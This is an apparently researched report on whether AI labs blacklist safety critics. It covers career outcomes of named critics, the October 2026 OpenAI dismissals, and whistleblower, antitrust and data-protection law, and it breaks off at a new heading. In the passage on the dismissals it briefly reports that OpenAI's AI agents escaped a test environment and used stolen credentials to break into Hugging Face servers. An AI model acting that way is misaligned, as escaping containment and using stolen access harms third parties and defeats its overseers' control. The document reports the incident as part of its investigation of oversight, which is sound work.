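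The British case shows that a blacklist can last without this kind of pressure if employers see enough commercial benefit. Labs have a somewhat similar interest, because a safety objection can delay a launch much as a safety dispute could delay a building. But a lab would usually gain less by keeping a critic out, because one researcher can rarely stop a launch alone, whereas a militant electrician could sometimes bring a whole site out on strike.

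## Where critics of AI labs worked next

If frontier labs refuse to hire critics, the critics' later careers should show some sign of it. At least twenty people have publicly fallen out with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft over AI since 2018, and most have said publicly where they went next.

The table starts with critics who joined a rival lab. "None known" means the person does not appear to have said publicly that an employer withdrew an offer or rejected them over the dispute.

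| Person | Employer and dispute | How they left | Next work | Claim of a lost offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI; said safety had lost out to products | Resignation, May 2024 | Rival lab: Anthropic | None known |
| William Saunders | OpenAI; signed the 2024 letter, testified to the Senate | Resignation, February 2024 | Rival lab: Anthropic, after METR | None known |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI; helped organize the 2024 letter | Left in 2021, before the letter | Rival lab: Anthropic, after safety nonprofits | None known |
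| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI; the company alleged a leak | Dismissal, April 2024 | Rival lab: Anthropic, plus a university post | None known |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google; looked for evidence about Gebru's exit | Dismissal, February 2021 | Other company: Hugging Face | None known |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI; signed the 2024 letter | Left before the letter | Nonprofit: Alignment Research Center | None known |
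| Jack Poulson | Google; opposed a censored search engine for China | Resignation, 2018 | Own organization: Tech Inquiry | A warning about talking to the press |
| Timnit Gebru | Google; co-wrote a paper on the risks of language models | 2020; dismissal by her account, resignation by Google's | Own organization: DAIR | Expected blacklisting, described no rejection |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI; refused its exit terms, helped organize the 2024 letter | Resignation, April 2024 | Own organization: AI Futures Project | None known |
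| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI; criticized the labs' security | Dismissal, April 2024 | Own organization: an investment fund | None known |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI; said no lab was ready for human-level AI | Resignation, October 2024 | Own organization: AVERI, which promotes audits of labs | None known |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI; said the pace of AI development terrified him | Resignation, late 2024 | Self-employed: writes a newsletter | None known |
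| Shane Jones | Microsoft; warned regulators about an image generator | Did not leave | Same employer | None known |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic; warned that the world was in peril | Resignation, February 2026 | Planned a poetry degree | None known |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic; said AI's builders believe it could kill everyone | Resignation, September 2026 | Unknown | None known |
| Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI; signed the 2024 letter | Resignation, June 2024 | Unknown: does not name his employer | None known |
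| Ramana Kumar | Google DeepMind; signed the 2024 letter | Left before the letter | Unknown | None known |
| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni | OpenAI; safety posts, work with outside evaluators | Dismissal, October 2026 | Unknown | None known |

### Critics who joined a rival lab

Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. As he left, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as quoted in Fortune (2024). Less than two weeks later he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same research, according to *The Breaking Point* (2025). His criticism didn't stop Anthropic from hiring him, but he had accused its main competitor of neglecting what Anthropic says it cares about most, so few critics would find it easier to get hired.

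Asking Congress to regulate the industry evidently doesn't rule out a job at a frontier lab. William Saunders told the US Senate that he quit OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly on its own (Saunders, 2024). He also called for outside testing and an independent oversight body, which would constrain every lab. Afterward he worked for a time at the evaluator METR (METR, *William Saunders*). He is now at Anthropic, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

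The signers of the 2024 letter are a fairer sample than a collection of famous cases, because they signed before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. Seven signed by name. Saunders and Ziegler work at Anthropic, and the one current employee who signed by name still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Hilton run nonprofits. Wainwright has had a technical job at an undisclosed organization since August 2024, two months after he left OpenAI. Kumar's employer is unknown, but he leads an open-source project that checks software for the Ethereum blockchain.

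Three of the seven people who signed by name work at a frontier lab. This makes a blanket refusal to hire critics unlikely, but particular labs could still refuse. Nobody has reported how many of the other four wanted a lab job. Six more people signed anonymously, so outsiders can't follow their careers.

Izmailov's case concerns an accusation, since he is not known to have criticized OpenAI in public. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company fired him and Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what either was supposed to have leaked. On his website, Izmailov describes himself as a researcher at Anthropic and an assistant professor at New York University. *Pavel Izmailov*, a profile on the careers site The Org, dates the Anthropic job to May 2024. If that date is right, Anthropic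 hired him within weeks of OpenAI firing him.

All four people in the table who reached a rival lab went to Anthropic. Many researchers who never criticized a lab have made the same move. In *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, Brandom (2026) wrote that Anthropic was continuing to pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research there. Anthropic's willingness to hire people who criticize other labs gives them some protection, but it doesn't help someone whose complaint is about Anthropic.

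A better test would be whether OpenAI or Google hires a competitor's critic. One hint that OpenAI might is a reader's comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a 2026 resignation essay by a researcher who had spent months pressing Google's leaders to limit military uses of its AI. The reader wrote that OpenAI's safety team had tried to recruit the researcher. The comment is second-hand, though, and trying to recruit someone is not the same as offering them a job.

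### Critics who started something or stayed where they were

Six people in the table went to work for themselves, with very different amounts of money. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, started with more than $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and other foundations, according to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*. In 2019, Poulson founded Tech Inquiry, which investigates technology companies' government contracts. He runs it as a volunteer and works as an independent journalist, according to AIWI's *Jack Poulson*. Aschenbrenner's fund manages more than a billion dollars.

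Starting an organization is weak evidence for or against blacklisting. Someone might do it because every lab had refused them or because they never wanted to work for a lab again. Gebru said she no longer wanted to work at a large technology company. Poulson had resigned over what Google was building, so he was unlikely to apply to a competitor to build something similar.

Some critics keep their jobs. In March 2024, Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to US regulators and the company's board to say that Microsoft's image generator too easily produced harmful pictures (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Two years later, AIWI's *Case Studies* still listed him as a Microsoft employee.

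When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two of its employees publicly backed some of what he had said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Much of this tolerance probably exists because labs can't easily replace their best researchers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to donate a further $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers publicly criticized the group. But these were broad objections about danger and politics. An employee who accuses named managers of breaking a safety rule is harder for a lab to tolerate, and a junior employee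 has less leverage.

### How exit terms affected Kokotajlo's later work

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and never to mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo's was worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He refused anyway because he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". OpenAI dropped the policy after Vox exposed it, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

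These terms would have let him train models at a rival but made it very hard to run an organization that comments freely on what OpenAI is doing, which is close to what he does now. An agreement like this therefore keeps people out of watchdog work but not ordinary jobs, even if no employer refuses to hire them.

Money matters too, because a person with savings can start a nonprofit or wait a year for the right job. Coxon had less of this protection. He told Axios that he quit Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). People who leave early ordinarily lose unvested shares, so Anthropic did not need to threaten him.

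More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreement, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. Only five have said publicly that the company released them. People who signed and stayed silent would make a good comparison group for people who spoke out. If the silent group found lab jobs much more easily than people with similar experience who spoke out, that would be a sign of blacklisting. No public study has made this comparison.

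### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni, who all worked on safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before.

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was the two organizations' technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

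The three researchers said that Wang, a program manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for pacing in July.

On October 8 the three published an open letter. They addressed it to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The letter runs to four pages, and much of it is about what OpenAI should do next. They asked the company to:

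- preserve its ability to monitor what its most advanced models are doing;
- keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company;
- let its own safety researchers go on talking openly with researchers elsewhere.

The fired employees denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They also denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR, and feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify cutting METR off. Forlini quoted them as writing that abrupt dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

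Each of them also posted an account of the reason OpenAI had given.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job." |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He "never shared company IP" |
| Wang | Reading an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

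Korbak said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the stated reason a pretext and believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He invited the company to write to them with any specific concern. Wang warned those still at OpenAI that they "could be next, without being told why" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

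OpenAI replied publicly on October 9. It accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

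OpenAI made a general accusation in public but did not say what information each person had allegedly mishandled. It also did not release its evidence, so nobody outside the company can check the accusation. A company can have decent reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, including the privacy of others involved.

The two accounts partly overlap. Wang agrees that she had access to an executive's inbox after she no longer needed it, and using that access could well break a reasonable rule. OpenAI might have found real violations and still punished them more harshly than usual because of who committed them. OSHA advises comparing the punishment with how the employer treats people who raised no concern. That comparison would help here, but only OpenAI knows whether it fired other employees who had used leftover access or had spoken just as freely to METR.

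One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four organizations assessing its work from inside. The announcement supports OpenAI's claim that it still wants outside evaluators, but it doesn't show why the company fired three people who had worked with them or spoken up for them.

None of the three was publicly known to have a new job by early December. Two months is too short to conclude much from this, because people often take a break after a dismissal and some don't announce a job until they have started it.

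### Why an accusation matters even if it is false

A hiring manager at another lab who reads "breach of trust" can't see OpenAI's files, so the manager has to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose Lab A makes the same accusation against Dana, the invented safety researcher, and she then applies to Lab B. Suppose also that she is worth $1 million more to Lab B than the next candidate, but that if she did leak secrets, she will do it again and cost Lab B $20 million. Hiring her then makes sense only if the chance that the accusation is true is below 5 percent ($1 million ÷ $20 million), so a manager who is 90 percent sure she is innocent will still turn her down.

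If Dana were a star worth $10 million more than the next candidate, the limit would be 50 percent, and the same manager would hire her. An unproven accusation therefore does the most damage to people a lab could easily replace. It also hurts people seeking safety jobs more than those seeking many other jobs, because safety researchers handle unreleased models and incident reports. An evaluator that works inside OpenAI would face an extra difficulty, since it could hardly assign one of the three to that work. METR declined to comment on the firings.

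Vague accusations are harder to answer than specific ones. When Google fired Mitchell in 2021, it accused her of taking confidential business documents and colleagues' private data off its internal network, according to Fortune (2021). The charge was serious but specific enough to answer, and she explained that she had been looking for files about Gebru's dismissal. A vaguer charge such as "mishandled sensitive information" could mean anything from carelessly forwarding one email to giving a competitor the design of a model. A manager who knows nothing more may well imagine something closer to the second.

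Hugging Face hired Mitchell to start that October, eight months after her dismissal, Silicon Republic reported. A biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gives her current title as chief ethics scientist. Hugging Face is not a frontier lab, and it had a particular reason to hire her because it wanted to build ethics into its products. Izmailov moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI and then Google hired Barret Zoph, so at least three people found good jobs despite public allegations. These cases don't show how many other employers were put off.

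An accusation that has nothing to do with secrets may also deter other labs from hiring a critic. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male coworker because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO. If another lab hired a manager after such an accusation and a similar complaint followed, it would have to explain why it had ignored the warning. Its lawyers might advise against hiring her whether or not the accusation was true.

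### First-hand accounts of closed doors

No critic of a frontier lab appears to have said publicly that another lab withdrew an offer because of the criticism, though a few people have described something close to it.

Poulson recalled that the interviewer at his Google exit interview said the company could forgive his politics "as long as you don't do something unforgivable, like speaking to the press". He then spoke to the press, and the remark suggests that Google would have held this against him if he had wanted to come back. This is one person's memory of one conversation, and it concerns only Google.

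Anika Collier Navaroli, who had worked on safety policy at Twitter, testified to Congress in 2022 about the company's decisions before the attack on the US Capitol. In The Markup's *Whistleblowing While Black*, she said she had given up a comfortable income to "now work for a literal fraction of what I used to make". She did not describe an employer rejecting her, however, and she had already moved from Twitter to another large technology company and then to a university before she testified.

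Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla, had the starkest outcome. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he "cannot find work", according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*. Tesla is not a frontier lab, and AIWI's summary does not name an employer that turned him down or give a reason. A similar case in frontier AI would be much stronger evidence than anything in the table.

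### Who is missing from the record

Krupski is one of six named whistleblowers whose stories AIWI has published. Three of them founded organizations, one still works where he raised his concerns, and Krupski is unemployed. AIWI does not classify the sixth in its count. It concludes that outcomes vary but "are not universally negative", and that many whistleblowers start nonprofits or continue in the field.

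This is true, but one good outcome among the six would be enough to make it true. AIWI found more than 70 cases and has so far published 22, of which 16 involve anonymous people. It relied on public information, invited the whistleblowers to comment, and did not contact the companies. Three of the six named people worked at Tesla, Facebook and Microsoft, so the group is weak evidence about frontier labs in particular.

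The larger problem is a selection effect, which also affects studies of famous whistleblowers. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. These people are unusually employable. A junior researcher who complained to a manager, left, and was turned down for five jobs would not appear in such a count.

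Many visible critics also never sought another job at a lab. Sharma left Anthropic to pursue a poetry degree, according to *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”* (Pring, 2026). Others wanted the freedom to publish or no longer believed in what the labs were doing. It would be a mistake to count these critics as either having avoided a blacklist or been victims of one.

A critic can also seem to have found work easily after speaking out when the new employer had made its decision beforehand. The Markup reports that whistleblowers' lawyers encourage them to secure a new job before they disclose anything. For people who take this advice, any trouble finding work would come at the next job change, which reporters are less likely to follow.

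Nobody has described a withdrawn offer, but that could be the most likely outcome even if blacklisting were common. Suppose six critics applied to labs, and each had a 50 percent chance of losing an offer because of their criticism. If one in five of those who lost an offer would say so publicly, each critic would have a 10 percent chance of complaining publicly. The chance that none of the six would do so is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent.

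If half of them would complain, the chance of hearing no complaints falls to 0.75⁶, or 18 percent. People who have already criticized one lab in public may be more willing than most to criticize another, but they would first have to know why the lab rejected them, and the lab almost certainly would not tell them. The lack of complaints is therefore modest evidence against widespread blacklisting of famous critics and almost no evidence about unknown ones.

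### Leaving for a rival and going to the press

Leike criticized OpenAI in front of a large audience when he left, though people sometimes cite him as an example of leaving quietly. Unlike some other critics, he published no internal documents and went straight to a competitor. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who joined Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate on safe AI, left much more quietly.

Employers probably care more about what a critic revealed than about how many people heard it. Saunders spoke to the Senate, and Anthropic still hired him. Jones went to regulators and kept his job at Microsoft. Both put their names to their concerns, and neither is known for passing a company's secrets to a reporter. Hiring managers have most reason to fear critics who have given a journalist a lab's confidential documents, but no one in the table is known to have done that and then joined another lab.

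Saunders took longer than Leike to reach Anthropic, but he spent part of that time campaigning for regulation, and Leike was a well-known team leader whom any safety group would have wanted immediately. The delay therefore does not show that Saunders was penalized for testifying. Isolating the effect of going public would require comparing two researchers of similar standing who left the same lab at the same time, applied for the same jobs, and differed only in whether they had spoken out.

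Insiders seem to regard anonymity as safer. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people at AI companies took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. It also reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT to compare articles containing leaked information with internal messages and identify who had access to that information. Anyone identified this way would probably be fired for leaking, whatever the leak was about, and the next employer might hear only the reason for the firing.

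A quiet exit avoids these risks, but outsiders learn less from it. OpenAI's exit terms became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign them and said so. If he had signed and moved to a competitor, his career would have been at least as safe, but hundreds of former colleagues might still be bound by a promise they could not mention.

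## How a hidden refusal to hire can be proved, and which laws apply

Suppose four labs have rejected Dana, the invented researcher who complained about skipped safety tests at Lab A. To win a case against Lab B, she needs both evidence of why its managers turned her down and a law that forbids that reason, and she could easily have only one of these.

### Getting evidence from inside the labs

A lawsuit offers the most access to evidence. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant emails and notes and question its staff under oath. This process produced millions of pages in the no-poach case against technology companies.

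But a judge can dismiss a case before that stage. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that people who allege a secret agreement between competitors must first give facts that make one plausible. Similar behavior by competitors, such as four rejections in a row, is not enough. Dana would therefore need some evidence of an agreement before she could see the emails that might prove it. The employees in the no-poach case had an advantage because the Justice Department had already investigated.

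A retaliation claim against Lab B alone is easier to start because it doesn't require an agreement. She would still need evidence linking the rejection to her complaint, such as a keen recruiter going silent the day after a reference call.

A data-access request is much cheaper. In Britain and the European Union, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, normally free and within a month. OpenAI's *Global Employee and Contractor Privacy Policy* says the company holds data on applicants and interview candidates, and makes the prospective employer responsible for answering such requests. Anthropic's *Employee Candidate Privacy Notice* (2025) says it keeps records on applicants in Britain, the EU and Switzerland. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and an interviewer's notes are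 very similar. California has given job applicants a comparable right since 2023, which may matter more because so many lab jobs are there.

The answer may leave out the most important document, because Britain exempts job references given in confidence. Dana could receive the notes from all her interviews but not the reference that lost her the offer. Companies can also withhold legal advice, and a phone call that nobody wrote down leaves no record to request. Even so, asking takes her little effort, and a note such as "see her post about Lab A" would be strong evidence.

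Insiders can provide evidence that isn't in the files. A recruiter at Lab B might remember a manager saying that Dana would write about the lab next. If several labs had agreed to avoid her, the recruiter might have some protection under the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020, which covers employees who report antitrust crimes. The first company to confess to such a crime can also usually avoid prosecution, so each lab would have a reason to confess before the others. Neither rule helps if Lab B acted alone, because the recruiter would then be revealing confidential hiring discussions about something that may be legal.

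### How many critics a study would need

Researchers often test for hiring discrimination by sending employers invented applications that differ in only one respect. This would be very hard to do with frontier labs. An invented researcher would need papers, coauthors and former colleagues, and a hiring manager could find out in minutes that nobody at the lab on her résumé had heard of her. If she was supposed to be a public critic, the testers would also have to fabricate her published criticism. The test would end when a lab asked to interview her, before labs normally check references.

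Researchers could instead ask recruiters to rate profiles they know are invented, then introduce them to real candidates who match the preferences shown in their ratings. This gives recruiters a reason to answer honestly. Half the profiles could mention a public complaint about safety. But a lab that avoids critics would have little reason to take part.

Researchers could study career records without the labs' cooperation. They could match each critic with colleagues of similar seniority who left the same lab in the same year without speaking out, then compare their later careers. Finding enough critics would be difficult.

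Suppose 60 percent of ordinary researchers who apply to other labs get an offer, compared with 40 percent of critics. A study should have a good chance of detecting this gap (80 percent is the usual target) and only a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when none exists. The number of people it needs in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

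The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance, with 0.5 as the average offer rate. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap requires about four times as many people.

About twenty people are publicly known to have fallen out with a large AI company over AI, far fewer than 97. Ordinary researchers are easier to find, so a study could match each critic with five of them.

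| Offer rate for critics, if others get 60% | People in each group, if groups are equal | Critics needed, with five colleagues each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 388 | 231 |
| 40% | 97 | 58 |
| 20% | 23 | 14 |

A small study could therefore detect a nearly complete blacklist, but not a moderate penalty. Even the 14 critics in the last row would all need to have applied to labs, and public profiles don't show who applied. Researchers could ask critics about their applications in confidence, though people with a bad experience might be more willing to answer.

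A clear gap could also have an innocent cause. For example, critics may apply mainly to small safety teams, where everyone's chances are poor. A gap across the field would not show why Lab B rejected Dana, although it might persuade a judge to take her claim more seriously.

### Which complaints the law protects in the United States

Most whistleblower laws protect certain reports to certain people, not criticism in general. California's main law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. They have to tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, so a public post doesn't count.

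SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, added whistleblower protections in January 2026. They cover reports that a lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed had defined employees more broadly.

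*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes the catastrophic threshold as too high. The criticism is fair, but the threshold doesn't apply to reports that a lab broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Lab A committed in its framework to the tests that Dana's team skipped, she was reporting a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 probably protects her whatever her job was. A lab that ignores its own safety protocol may now be breaking California law, although in 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* used this as an example of risky but lawful conduct.

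Federal law has no equivalent for AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud or securities violations at publicly traded companies. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI employees turned to securities law in a 2024 complaint about the company's exit agreements. Sarbanes-Oxley is more useful now that Anthropic has gone public. A researcher who reported that Anthropic had misled its shareholders about its safety tests might have a claim, but one who reported a danger that the company had honestly disclosed probably would not.

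The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. New York already uses a similar standard for public health and safety. The bill covers complaints to managers, regulators and Congress, but not to the press or the public.

The U.S. Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, and there was no sign by early December that it had become law. A companion bill in the House of Representatives has the same wording on blacklisting. In June, two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. Congress often finishes that bill in December, so this could change quickly.

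Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another proposal, drafted by two House members, that might weaken state protections by suspending parts of SB 53. It had not become law by early December either.

### Which law reaches each kind of blacklisting

The table assumes that Dana made a report the relevant whistleblower law protects. Antitrust and data protection law don't depend on that.

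| What happens to Dana | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A won't take her back | Retaliation laws that cover former employees | Whistleblower Directive | Whistleblowing law, though a new application may fall outside it |
| Lab A gives a damaging reference | The same laws, and Labor Code section 1050 in California if the reference is false | Whistleblower Directive | Whistleblowing law |
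| Lab B avoids her on its own | California law in some cases, little elsewhere | Uncertain | Almost nothing |
| The labs agree to avoid her or share a list | Antitrust law | Whistleblower Directive and competition law | Competition and data protection law |

Section 1050 makes it a crime in California to use misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting a job, and the victim can sue for three times their losses. It would apply if Dana's old manager gave Lab B a reference falsely saying that she had leaked secrets, but not if the manager truthfully mentioned her post. If the manager called her "difficult", a court might treat that as an opinion rather than a misrepresentation.

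California also gives employers a privilege against defamation claims when they answer another employer's reference request without malice and on credible evidence. The employer may also say whether it would rehire the person. The privilege doesn't cover comments about speech or activities that other laws protect, so a manager takes a risk by telling Lab B that Dana reported Lab A to a regulator.

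A truthful reference can still be unlawful retaliation. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), the Supreme Court let a former employee sue over a bad reference that he said was punishment for a discrimination complaint. Courts disagree about whether other laws, including the False Claims Act, cover former employees. One federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the act covers only retaliation during employment, but another in 2021 allowed a whistleblower to sue a hospital under it for allegedly blacklisting him after it fired him. The AI whistleblower bill would avoid this dispute because it expressly protects former employees.

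**Refusal to rehire.** Lab A can't use a do-not-rehire list to punish someone for a report that the law protects. If the lab lists everyone it dismisses for poor performance, Dana would have to show that her complaint contributed to her being on the list.

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can treat a no-poach agreement between competing employers as automatically illegal if it isn't part of a legitimate joint project. A group boycott, in which companies agree not to deal with someone, is automatically illegal only in some circumstances. Otherwise, the person suing has to show harm to competition, and labs might argue that excluding one researcher barely affects the market.

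In 1957 the Supreme Court let the football player William Radovich proceed with an antitrust case against the National Football League. He alleged that the league blacklisted him after he left for a rival league in 1946, and that it warned an affiliated club of severe penalties for hiring him. Antitrust law could help a critic who had only written a public post because, unlike whistleblower law, it doesn't depend on whether the critic made a protected report.

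If the labs paid an outside firm for files on researchers, as British construction companies did for files on workers, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would probably apply too. It requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission for such a report and show the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

### A lab that decides alone

Suppose no law required the tests Lab A skipped, and Lab A's published framework didn't mention them. Dana described the problem in a public post that revealed no secrets. A manager at Lab B reads the post, calls nobody, and writes in an email, "Good candidate, but she'd do the same to us." Lab B rejects her, and she later obtains the email.

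She has excellent evidence but probably no case. There was no agreement, so antitrust law doesn't apply. Nobody at Lab A lied about her, and she didn't report a violation. She might argue that her post was political activity, which California protects to some extent, but a complaint about one company's tests is a weak example.

Her position in California would be much better if she had reported a violation of the law to her managers. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to retaliate against someone for making such a report in a former job, as Wilson and colleagues also describe. Section 98.6 lets applicants bring a claim if an employer refuses to hire them because of one. California has therefore closed part of the gap, for people who report illegal conduct through the right channels.

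Most federal whistleblower laws protect "employees", and courts don't always count applicants as employees. In *Vander Boegh v. EnergySolutions* (2014), a landfill manager at a Kentucky nuclear site had reported environmental violations. A new contractor took over the landfill and didn't hire him. The appeals court rejected his claims under several federal laws because he had applied to the contractor but never worked for it. The Labor Department's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley do include applicants, but only for reports about fraud and securities violations.

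A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), forbids anyone, not only the person's own employer, to interfere with a person's livelihood in retaliation for truthfully reporting a possible federal crime to law enforcement. Prosecutors would have to prove that Lab B intended to retaliate, though, and a manager who was only worried about future criticism could plausibly deny that intent.

The AI whistleblower bill might not help either. It forbids an "employer" to blacklist and defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work. Lab B has never paid Dana. Her lawyer could argue that Lab B is still an employer because it pays many other covered individuals, but the bill also refers to "the employer of the covered individual", which suggests that it means the company she worked for. Congress could remove the doubt by adding applicants to the definition.

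The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which the U.S. Senate passed in May, would replace "an employee" with "a protected individual" in the whistleblower law for defense contractors. This could matter to labs with military contracts, but how much it helps applicants depends on how the final law defines "protected individual."

Someone who learns the reason late may also miss a deadline. The AI bill uses the complaint procedure from aviation, where workers have 90 days to complain to the government, according to Wilson and colleagues. Dana could easily take longer than that to find out why Lab B rejected her. The bill gives her up to three years from learning the facts to sue, but she has to file the government complaint first. A court might allow extra time if Lab B had hidden its reason.

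The procedure can also be slow. An investigation into a complaint by John Barnett, a whistleblower at Boeing, took nearly four years. The AI bill would at least let Dana go to court if the Labor Department did not decide within 180 days.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive makes Dana's case easier to prove. If she shows that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had a good reason. That would be a big advantage for someone whose only evidence is a short rejection email.

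Since August 2, 2026, the directive has also covered reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a test could violate it. The EU has launched an online tool for reporting concerns securely, according to Transformer.

Public criticism has less protection. Dana went from her managers to the public without reporting to an authority. The directive would generally protect her post only if she reasonably believed that the public faced an imminent or obvious danger, or that going to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little.

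It is unclear whether the directive covers Lab B's refusal. Lab B has no agreement with anyone, so its refusal doesn't match Article 19's description of blacklisting. But the article bans every form of retaliation, and the directive's general definition covers any harmful act that occurs in a work-related context and is prompted by a report. The definition doesn't require the old employer to be responsible, so Dana could argue that Lab B's refusal counts as retaliation. National courts would have to decide, and the argument is weaker if Lab B made its decision in San Francisco.

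Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive's protections and never adopted them, which casts doubt on Transformer's suggestion that many still apply there. British whistleblowing law protects workers, including after they leave, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) that it doesn't generally cover outside job applicants. A researcher whom Google DeepMind rejected in London for criticizing another lab would therefore struggle to bring a whistleblowing claim.

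Britain also introduced regulations specifically against blacklists in 2010, after the construction scandal. They forbid companies to compile, sell or use lists of people's union membership or activities in order to discriminate against them. Applicants can sue, and if the facts point to a blacklist, the employer has to show that it didn't use one. But the regulations wouldn't cover a list of researchers who had criticized AI labs unless the criticism was part of union activity.

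The Employment Rights Act 2025 doesn't remove this limit. It lets the government make wider regulations, for example on lists that employers use to discriminate even though nobody compiled them for that purpose. It also added sexual harassment to the subjects on which British law protects whistleblowers, but that doesn't help safety critics. A secret list of AI critics would probably still break data protection law, because companies normally have to tell people what information they collect about them and why.

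### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

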